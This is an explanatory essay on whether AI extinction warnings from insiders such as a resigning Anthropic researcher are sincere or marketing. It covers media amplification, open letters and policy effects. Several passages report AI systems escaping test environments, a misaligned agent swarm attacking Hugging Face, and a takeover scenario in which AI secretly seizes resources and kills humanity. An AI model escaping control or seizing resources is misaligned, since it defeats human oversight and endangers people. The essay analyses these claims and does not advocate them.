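A change of mind is most informative when it comes from someone who examined the arguments closely, was outside the safety community and had reasons to resist its conclusions. Hinton and Bengio partly fit this description, because they had spent their careers developing the technology they now warn about. A sceptical researcher who repeated an experiment on AI deception, expecting it to fail, and got the same result would fit it better.

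## Whether money and career interests explain what experts say

A warning is more persuasive when it goes against the speaker's interests, but it is surprisingly hard to tell whether a warning from an AI company does. In September 2026, people at Anthropic said that AI could kill everyone, weeks before the company sold shares to the public. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate "fear marketing".

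### Fear as an advertisement

The marketing charge combines four claims:

- Saying that a product could end the world advertises how powerful it is.
- The promise of such power attracts investors.
- Fear leads to regulation that large firms can afford and small rivals can't.
- Talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, makes the first and last of these claims. She told the BBC that the alarms are "just part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", and that companies use them to distract from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers (Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026)). An editorial in Nature, which the AI Now Institute in New York reposted, argues that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build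 it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. Amba Kak, the institute's director, told the journal that tech leaders' letters are "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation". Bareis and colleagues also think that speculation about extinction makes it harder to regulate present harms.

Some of these critics think the warnings produce rules that protect large firms, while *Nature* says they help firms avoid rules. A company could want both, by backing mild rules that it already meets in order to prevent stricter ones. But if every position on regulation counts as evidence of marketing, a company's position doesn't help much in judging whether its warnings are marketing.

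The claim about investors is more plausible than it sounds. A carmaker wouldn't boast that its cars are deadly, because buyers can avoid the danger by not buying one. But investors can't protect themselves from AI by not buying AI shares. Suppose an investor with $100 thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone and a 90% chance that the shares triple. Only the second outcome matters to the choice, and in that outcome the shares are worth $300.

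Ball makes a subtler version of the charge in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of "super-smart men" whose inventions most of us can't understand, and that they now seem to believe it. On this account, a warning can be sincere and still serve the company. He is also dismayed that journalists rarely asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from.

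Marketing can't explain where the idea of an AI takeover came from, since Turing and Good had no AI company to promote. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, its current chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime (Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*). Marketing could still help explain why companies keep repeating the idea.

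### The opposite charge

Companies also have reasons to play down the danger, because frightened voters may demand bans and frightened customers may stay away. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Coxon wrote that executives tone down their language for journalists but admit in private that they are afraid. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made a similar accusation. A CBS News headline quotes him as saying "For too long the industry lied" about the risks (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

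Amodei had sounded more guarded in January. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) told readers to avoid "doomerism" and complained that some of "the least sensible voices" had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024. The essay was mostly about serious risks, but he kept his distance from the people who sounded most alarmed.

Sceptics have interests too. LeCun's company needs investors to believe that language models are a dead end. Marcus has founded two AI companies, one of which Uber bought, and has written five books (WGBH's *Gary Marcus*). In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he describes AI scepticism as "a kind of intellectual movement" and himself as one of its better-known members. Anyone in that position would lose readers and standing by changing sides. So would a leading figure in AI safety, a field that depends heavily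 on philanthropic funding.

The two charges about companies make different predictions:

| What to check | If warnings are marketing | If companies play the danger down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who resign to speak | They keep shares that could gain from the publicity | Companies try to keep them quiet |
| Statements to investors | Warnings peak before a share sale and then fade | Investors hear less than the staff believe |
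| Regulation | Companies back rules that hurt their rivals most | Companies spend money to fight rules |

People who simply believe what they say should sometimes be willing to pay a price for saying it.

### People who risked money to speak

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, even though his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. Vox published the terms in May, and OpenAI then dropped them, so he kept the shares. But he didn't know that would happen when he refused, so his decision is good evidence that he was sincere.

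Coxon's sacrifice is harder to value. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He said he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But he still has shares in OpenAI, which could rise in value if investors conclude that AI is extremely powerful and fall if governments ban further progress. He probably wasn't trying to raise OpenAI's value, since he accused it as well and suggested a temporary ban.

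Critics can answer that fame is also a reward. People who resign in public may get book deals, invitations and jobs at safety organisations, and Kokotajlo became much better known after leaving. But $1.7 million is a lot to give up for attention that might never have come. The marketing charge explains these two cases badly, and OpenAI's exit terms fit the opposite charge. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, so his warning lacks the same kind of evidence.

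### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and devoted 93 of the 335 pages (28%) to risks to shareholders' money, while SpaceX had devoted 38 of more than 250 (about 15% at most) (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic told investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It had also planned to say that the returns on its safety spending are unclear and that it has to keep releasing models to stay competitive (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

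Investors therefore heard much the same warning as the public, which counts against the idea that Anthropic was hiding the danger from them. The warning is weaker evidence of what the company's leaders believe, because shareholders can sue a company that leaves out a serious risk. Lawyers therefore tend to list everything, and Anthropic's list also includes failing to keep important staff. In a letter in the same filing, the founders do use the danger as part of the sales pitch, writing that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world enjoy AI's benefits "and avoid its dangers".

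### Amodei's response to the resignation

Amodei largely sided with Coxon. In a CNN interview on 13 September, five days after the resignation, he said that he and Coxon agreed on far more than they disagreed on. His long essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had come out on 12 September. In it, he argued for slowing down because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and because the July attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that their governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

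As paddo points out, Amodei agreed with Coxon about the problem but not the solution. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving AI's abilities, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also expected a coordinated slowdown to give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, argues that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic. For example, the government would make rivals adopt tests Anthropic already uses, and badly paid evaluators would end up applying for jobs at the company they were checking. Albergotti (2026),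 in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests another commercial motive: spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

These are good reasons not to let Amodei write the rules. They are weaker evidence about his motives, because a company that really believed in its safety tests would also use them and want its rivals to. The sacrifices Anthropic makes when its rivals don't have to are better evidence.

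On 30 November, after the share sale, Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed laws to limit how fast AI can improve itself. He could have dropped the warnings by then if they had only been for the sale. The sequel's tone was more reassuring, however. He wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", and said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or some of its lead for the sake of its mission.

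Anthropic also made two commitments of its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving AI, and it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. For the law, Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that the decisive stage of self-improvement takes six more generations of models:

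- At 14 days each: 84 days in total
- At 60 to 90 days each: 360 to 540 days in total

The six-week delay probably costs Anthropic more than the 14-day wait, though outsiders can't tell whether the company would have delayed anyway. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, which is weak evidence that investors didn't expect the slowdown to hurt the company much. Amodei's behaviour since September fits someone who believes the danger is real and also badly wants his company to win.

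### What companies do about regulation

The conduct of AI companies looks much more like resisting regulation than using fear to obtain it. Their leaders have often asked for regulation in public while the companies opposed it in practice. Altman signed the extinction statement in May 2023, and the following month *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI law. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped back a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules in the United States.

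Anthropic is a partial exception. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. But *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises the company's leaked draft bill, which would have overridden so much state law that passing it might have been no better than passing nothing. Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, also credits Anthropic with taking bold stands at substantial cost.

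### Limits on what insiders can say

The most recent dispute about whether insiders can speak freely is over OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, which *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026. On 8 October the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies denying that they had mishandled sensitive information (Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026). OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

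Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what they shared, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company with a legitimate reason to protect secrets can also use that reason against people it finds inconvenient.

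The three also fear that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, silence from OpenAI's staff is poor evidence that they aren't worried. Social pressure can also silence skeptics. At Anthropic, where senior researchers say publicly that they are worried, an employee who thinks the danger is exaggerated may prefer not to say so.

### The certainty trough

A person's confidence may depend on their job for reasons other than money and career interests. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles for his book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how many assumptions went into them. People who were committed to the missile programme but only used the figures were much surer of them. Opponents of the missiles, and supporters of rival weapons such as bombers, were very doubtful. MacKenzie called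 the committed users' low uncertainty the "certainty trough", after the dip it makes on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work.

Views on AI risk partly fit this pattern. Hinton, who helped invent the methods, calls his estimate a wild guess, while Andreessen, who invests in companies that use them, puts the risk at 0%. But LeCun worked on the same methods as Hinton and is almost certain there is no danger. MacKenzie's engineers could also learn from missile test flights, whereas nobody has comparable experience of an AI takeover. The trough is therefore more useful for judging claims about whether a company's safety tests work than claims about takeover, because the people who run the tests should know the tests' faults better than the executives who quote the results.

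People close to the work don't always have doubts about it. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen studied climate modellers and argued in 2005 that some were too attached to their models to see faults that scientists who worked with observations noticed more easily. This is a reason to listen to outside evaluators of AI as well as its developers.

### How much to discount a statement

A financial or career interest should make a person's word count for less, but rarely for nothing. Suppose again that a listener starts with a 5% probability that the danger is real. The figures below are invented to show how the same warning can deserve different weights.

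| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Odds multiplied by | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone with no interest either way | 60% | 30% | 2 | 9.5% |
| Someone who gains from alarm | 80% | 64% | 1.25 | 6.2% |
| Someone who gains from reassurance | 30% | 10% | 3 | 13.6% |

A listener who can't tell whether an Anthropic researcher gains from alarm or from reassurance could treat the two as equally likely. The researcher would then warn 55% of the time if the danger is real and 37% of the time if it isn't, so a warning would raise the listener's estimate of the danger from 5% to about 7.3%, roughly half the increase that a disinterested speaker would produce. The same reasoning applies to reassurance from Huang, who sells chips, or from a critic with a sceptical audience. These discounts don't apply to arguments or experiments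 that other people can check.

Risking money on a belief can remove most of the doubt about whether someone is sincere, but the belief can still be wrong. In 2011, some followers of the American preacher Harold Camping spent their savings on telling people that Judgment Day would come on 21 May. Kokotajlo had better reasons for his beliefs, but listeners have to examine those reasons to know that, because he could have risked the same money for bad ones. Sincerity matters most when insiders report something they saw, such as a company skipping a safety test, because the main worry is that they are lying. An honest mistake is the main worry when they forecast extinction.

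## How news media and social media choose which experts are heard

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic after four months. Two days later, his warning had more than 150 million views on X, about 25 times as many as a post by Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence and resigned in 2024. Coxon was less senior than Leike and, by his own account, wasn't revealing any secrets, so neither seniority nor secrets can explain why he got more attention.

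### The resignation and the replies

Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He moved to Anthropic in 2026. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, he gave *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before posting his resignation on X on 8 September.

The Anthropic researcher who quit reported that AI developers fear for everyone's lives. He also predicted that AI systems would soon be able to break into any computer, transform whole fields overnight and gain "real power and resources". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out his argument more carefully than most reports. He said that the companies' safety work can't withstand the pressure to compete, though he didn't call it fake. He also said that researchers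 see the hazards but continue because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop, and that private companies shouldn't make this decision alone. His argument explains why people might keep building something they think could kill them, but it doesn't explain why that thing would kill them.

Hubinger publicly agreed that night and gave an estimate of more than 10%, but he also said that the risk from current models is low. *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026) reports that his main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves faster than people can follow. Two more Anthropic researchers backed Coxon, and one, Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate".

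The next day, in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would have to "cut corners" later. His post had said that neither company was acting responsibly, and many readers probably took this to mean that he had watched Anthropic skip safety checks. He may have meant that joining the race is itself irresponsible, which is a judgement about strategy that outsiders can also make.

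### What interviewers asked

By the end of that week Coxon had spoken to CNN, Fox News, NPR, CBS, *Wired*, *Time* and the podcaster Megyn Kelly. Anderson Cooper of CNN asked whether the companies' calls for regulation were "lip service", and Coxon answered that they are "begging to be regulated" (TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026)). Other interviewers questioned his motives. Bret Baier of Fox asked whether he had coordinated his resignation with anyone else, and he said no, according to The Daily Wire. Kelly asked about political motives and a possible connection to Senator Bernie Sanders's AI bill. She also asked how AI could kill everyone.

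These were reasonable questions, but someone can be sincere and still be wrong about extinction. Two other broadcasts, both from 9 September, show how little airtime the evidence could get.

In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), the host, Geoff Bennett, interviewed Amrith Ramkumar, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who had spoken to Coxon. Bennett asked why this warning had drawn attention and whether people in the industry raise alarms out of self-interest. Neither man explained where the 10% came from, and Bennett attributed it to Coxon instead of Hubinger. Ramkumar said that Coxon "no longer has skin in the game", although Coxon still held shares in OpenAI. The only critic Ramkumar named was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the president, and Sacks questioned Anthropic's motives. Viewers therefore heard that some people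 distrust the company but were not told that many researchers doubt the argument. Ramkumar did make clear that the worst scenarios were uncertain and depended on much more capable systems.

NPR did better on one point in *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns* (Pfeiffer and Huo, 2026), where the host, Sacha Pfeiffer, asked how extinction could come about. The reporter, Huo Jingnan, described AI systems that improve themselves, develop their own goals, secretly seize resources and wipe out humanity "because we are in the way". Huo added that "we're not there yet". But Huo covered the final steps, which critics dispute most, in a single sentence, and the only outside expert was Daniel Kokotajlo, who shares Coxon's fears. NPR did disclose that Anthropic supports it financially, so listeners could take that into account.

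The BBC's *Newsnight* interviewed Hinton the same day. When he called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied "Wow. Oh my god". Ball cites this exchange as an example of how people have learned to respond to such claims. It would have been more useful to ask Hinton what makes 10% more reasonable than 1%, especially since he has called these numbers wild guesses.

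Four questions would have helped audiences more than another question about motives:

- What did you see yourself, and what did colleagues tell you?
- Roughly how many colleagues share this fear, and how many don't?
- What is the probability based on, and what evidence would lower it?
- Which well-informed person disagrees with you, and what is their best argument?

Some journalists complained about the missing evidence. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that Coxon provided no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz called his post "vagueposting". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, because he had revealed only what was already public. Coxon could have given examples to support his claim that executives admit their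 fear in private, though no email could prove a forecast about superintelligence.

### Three resignations compared

Lichtenberg compares the attention Coxon received with the response to earlier resignations.

| | Jan Leike | Mrinank Sharma | Jacob Coxon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | May 2024 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Employer | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Work | Controlling superintelligence | Safeguards | Pretraining |
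| Main message | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | "The world is in peril" | AI could kill everyone by 2030 |
| Views on X | 6.1 million | About 1 million in 48 hours | Over 100 million within days |

The counts cover different periods, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it. Television coverage doesn't fully explain it either, because Sharma also reached a national audience through Good Morning America's *Top AI researcher warns 'world is in peril'* (2026).

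Endorsement by colleagues is one plausible explanation for the post's spread. Axios said Hubinger's reply made the warning "vastly more explosive", and Newport found the replies more shocking than the resignation. It is unusual for a company's head of alignment science to agree with someone who has just quit in protest. But Hubinger may have replied because the post was already spreading. Hourly view counts from before and after his reply would help show whether it drew more attention to the post.

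Hostility to data centres may have made people quicker to share warnings about AI, although disliking a data centre for its noise is no particular reason to expect extinction. Polls cited by Lichtenberg found that opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March 2026, just after Sharma resigned. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that worries about electricity bills and jobs had made AI a central issue in the November elections.

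Coxon told *Wired* that his warning drew wide attention because AI systems had recently escaped from their test environments, most famously in the attack on Hugging Face. His explanation fits the comparison with Leike and Sharma, who had no such incident to point to.

However, a fourth case suggests these three explanations aren't enough. Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the more than 1,100 AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter about slowing development. The letter had far more support from colleagues than Coxon did, the public had already turned against data centres, and AI systems had just escaped, but the reaction was much smaller than the reaction to Coxon in September. Pachocki also called for extreme caution in a September essay, shortly before Coxon resigned, and the response was again much smaller.

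Unlike the letter, Coxon had a simple story. He was a young man who gave up a lucrative job and said plainly that his colleagues think everyone might die, and he gave a date. Leike's post complained about his employer's priorities, although Lichtenberg calls it "nearly identical" to Coxon's. Sharma's message was even vaguer, and Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that he left partly to write poetry. The wording probably mattered at least as much as the political climate, though four cases that differ in so many ways aren't enough to be sure.

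### What a view count measures

X counts a view each time a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, and one person can add several views. So 150 million views could come from 15 million people who each saw the post ten times. News reports often treated views as separate viewers. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, said the posts reached more than 100 million people, and Lichtenberg wrote of over 100 million accounts.

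A view also doesn't show that someone read the post, believed it or cared. People who shared it to make fun of it raised the count too. The count also can't show whether AI will kill anyone, because the truth of Coxon's warning doesn't depend on how many people viewed it.

### Availability cascades

In a 1999 article on risk regulation, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how a claim can gain credibility through repetition. In what they called an availability cascade, people who hear a claim often recall it easily, so it seems more plausible to them. They then repeat it, and others hear it more often. One of their examples was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built near a chemical dump. They argued that public fear there had grown much faster than the evidence of harm.

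Two mechanisms drive such a cascade. In an informational cascade, people infer that a claim is probably true because others say it. In a reputational cascade, people repeat a claim, or keep their doubts quiet, because they want approval. For example, a politician who privately thinks extinction is unlikely may still call the danger urgent once every colleague has done so.

An informational cascade can go wrong even when everyone is sensible. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and people judge it one after another. Each person has some private evidence that points the right way 60% of the time, and can see what earlier people concluded. If the first two agree, the third should join them even if his or her own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after that should do the same. If the first two disagree, their judgments cancel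 out, and the next two people are in the same position as the first two.

- First two both right: 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%
- First two both wrong: 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%
- Chance that the cascade is right when it starts: 36 / (36 + 16) ≈ 69%

About three cascades in ten therefore spread a false claim, and an outside observer can't tell which ones. Even if a thousand people end up agreeing, their agreement contains no more information than the first two people had. If the same thousand people had judged independently, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

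Lichtenberg is therefore right that the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make him more credible than Sharma or Hinton. Calling the episode a cascade doesn't refute Coxon either, because cascades can spread true warnings about neglected dangers. They can also spread reassurance, and academics who dismissed AI safety as fringe because their colleagues did may have been part of one.

Chance also has a large effect on cascades. In an experiment published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants could not see other people's choices. The rest were split into separate groups and could see how often members of their own group had downloaded each song. One song of middling quality came first out of 48 in one group and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst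 rarely did very well, but early luck decided much of the rest. If September 2026 could be repeated eight times, Coxon's post might well get a few million views in several of the repeats.

People can also try to start a cascade on purpose. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet that calls the episode "an op", cites a researcher who found that officers of several groups campaigning for AI regulation had reposted Coxon within 15 minutes. That is weak evidence of a plan, because people who follow the subject for a living would be among the first to notice such a post. The evidence of organised effort is better elsewhere. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI safety groups were recruiting online content creators to spread their warnings, while political funds with Silicon Valley backing were trying to keep regulation light. Organised effort could have helped Coxon's post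 spread early on, but similar groups had been promoting similar warnings for years without getting anywhere near 100 million views.

### Prizes, godfathers and whistleblowers

Reporters rarely have time to assess an argument about AI, so they tell audiences why a speaker deserves attention. The labels they use are often accurate but irrelevant to the speaker's claim.

Hinton's Nobel Prize is almost no evidence about whether governments could stop a takeover. The Turing Award isn't a reason to favor one side either, because Hinton and Bengio shared it with LeCun, who disagrees with them about the risk. Axios has called both Hinton and LeCun a "godfather" of AI. An audience that hears only one of them introduced this way could easily conclude that the field's founders agree.

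Outlets labeled Coxon differently. Axios and Kelly's website called him a whistleblower, Gizmodo called him an "AI Doomlord", and Ball called him a junior researcher. "Whistleblower" is the most misleading label because it suggests he exposed specific wrongdoing. "Former Anthropic researcher" is accurate, but few listeners would know that pretraining isn't the work that deals most directly with keeping AI under control.

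Leaving a company also changes how people hear a speaker. Current employees may seem to be protecting their employer, whereas those who quit seem free to tell the truth. That impression is often fair, but people who quit are not a representative sample of researchers. Those who think the danger is exaggerated have no reason to resign over it, so a newsroom that relies on dramatic departures will hardly ever hear from them.

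### What a signature commits someone to

Open letters reduce the reputations of many signatories to one number that fits in a headline. The Future of Life Institute organised the first and third letters below, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised the second.

| Letter | Signatories | What they supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | More than 30,000, including Bengio, Russell, Musk and Marcus | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
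| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | More than 100,000, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
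| Employees' letter, July 2026 | More than 1,100 staff of leading AI companies | US government support for tools to slow AI development deliberately |

Signatories of these letters were not asked how likely they think a catastrophe is. Marcus signed the pause letter in the same year that he said the existential threats might be overblown. These positions are consistent because the letter also mentioned misinformation and lost jobs. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% could sincerely sign the 2023 statement, so it would be a mistake to report its signatories as people who expect AI to wipe out humanity.

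A signature doesn't commit anyone to act, either. Musk signed the call for a pause and announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later. Some lists also include false signatures at first. Someone added LeCun's name to the pause letter, and he had to say publicly that he hadn't signed it and disagreed with its premise.

The number of signatures is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people received the letter. If it went to 2,000 employees and 1,100 signed, most of them support it. If it went to 20,000, only 5.5% signed, and the rest may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never opened the email. Surveys also miss people who don't respond, but good ones report how many they invited.

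Letters also differ in what their signatories know. Prince Harry's and Steve Bannon's signatures are good evidence that worry about superintelligence crosses political lines, but not about machine learning itself. The employees' letter has fewer names but is more informative, because its signatories work on the systems and were asking their own industry to slow down.

### Who gets quoted

The best-known count of sources in AI news predates ChatGPT. In a study for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined 760 articles that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

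The shares may well have changed since then, and the study can't show how often AI news now mentions catastrophe. But it shows that reporters relied on industry sources long before anyone at Anthropic went viral, and mainly when the news was good. The sources who now warn of extinction are reaching an audience that companies built by promoting their products.

Selection can distort the range of opinion even without any bias towards industry. Suppose 10 of 100 experts are sure that AI will cause a catastrophe, 10 are sure that it won't, and 80 are uncertain. If producers are four times as likely to invite an expert who is sure as one who is uncertain, the 20 confident experts get half of the interviews. Viewers then see a field split between two camps, although most experts belong to neither. This is more worrying because Tetlock found that the most prominent experts tend to forecast less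 accurately.

Ball quotes Emily Bender, the linguist who accuses AI companies of using fear as advertising, as objecting to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that both those who promise AI will save the world and those who fear it will end it exaggerate what the technology can do. On this view, a debate between an optimistic executive and a frightened researcher is one-sided, because both assume that companies are close to building something superhuman. Ball agrees, and complains that journalists assumed AI's makers must know best.

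Bender is right that building AI doesn't make someone an expert on its effects. Inviting a linguist or a sociologist would also have raised questions about Coxon's claims that his colleagues had no reason to ask. But her criticism is a better reason to add other experts than to leave out the insiders. Scholars who study AI's present harms have no track record of forecasting takeovers either, and some of their doubts about what language models could do look weaker after the advances of 2026.

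Forlini complains that Coxon is vague, but she defends listening to people like him. She writes that "we need to hear from credible voices on the inside", and thinks his example might encourage others to speak in more detail. Stanciuc makes a different and stronger case for reporting Hubinger's reply, which is that the person responsible for alignment science at a leading company was describing the state of his own work. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence was newsworthy whatever anyone thinks of his 10% figure, and he is one of the few people in a position to make it.

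Reporters can also misrepresent expert opinion when they reassure. The Inquirer's April article stated that most AI experts in academia and industry say there is no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. The large surveys of AI researchers didn't ask that question. Many experts would probably agree that the danger isn't imminent, but in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, half of those asked gave at least a 5% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. Someone who read that article and then the Coxon coverage in September could have concluded that experts had changed their minds over the summer, but the main change was in which experts reporters quoted.

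## What warnings of catastrophe do to public opinion and policy

So far, warnings about extinction from AI appear to have had smaller effects than either their critics or the people who issue them expect. Emily Bender and other critics charge that such warnings, even if true, could do harm by drawing attention away from problems that AI is already causing. People who issue the warnings hope that alarm will push governments to act.

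### Do warnings distract people from present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested for such distraction among 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, which means they recorded their plans before collecting the data. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a cause of immediate harm or as beneficial, and then said how much various dangers worried them.

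The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Those harms worried them much more than catastrophe did.

The experiments had enough participants that a large distraction effect would have shown up, though a very small one might not have. If each experiment divided 3,600 people equally among the three kinds of headline, comparing two groups of 1,200 would reliably detect a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations, or roughly a sixth of a point on a typical seven-point scale.

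*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes further and argues that one worry about AI usually accompanies another. The experiments don't establish that, because worry about present harms didn't rise either. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems.

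Some campaigners complain instead that extinction warnings don't move people enough. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that the public responds more to talk of lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, and suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see how a story about extinction relates to their own lives. The team works for campaigning, communications and policy groups, so it has good reason to care about what mobilises people, but a message can do that without being accurate.

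### News, funding and laws

People answering a survey can be very worried about ten things at once, but an editor has to choose what goes on the one front page, and a funder has to choose what to support from a fixed budget. An experiment in which people read headlines for a few minutes can't measure how warnings affect those choices, or what happens after months of coverage.

Even when policymakers' time is limited, warnings can increase the total time they devote to AI. Suppose a parliamentary committee used to hold 5 hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. After a wave of warnings it holds 20, and 8 of them are about extinction. That leaves 12 for present harms, up from 5. If the total had stayed at 5 and 2 had been about extinction, only 3 would have been left for present harms.

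Laws and orders from 2023 look more like the first case. Five months after the extinction statement of May 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests and told government agencies to address discrimination, privacy and the effects on workers. In December, negotiators agreed on the European Union's AI Act, which restricts AI in hiring and policing and also covers "systemic" risks from the most capable models. Most of its rules on present harms date from a 2021 draft and remained in the act after a year of heavy news coverage of extinction. This is evidence against complete crowding out, but nobody knows what the laws would have contained without the warnings.

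Attendance at meetings is harder to expand. The British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 concentrated on the most advanced models, and more than a hundred organisations and individuals signed a letter complaining that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Researchers' time is also limited. The language researchers who have moved into AI safety might otherwise have worked on bias, though they might also have worked on an unrelated topic such as grammar.

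### What the public believes

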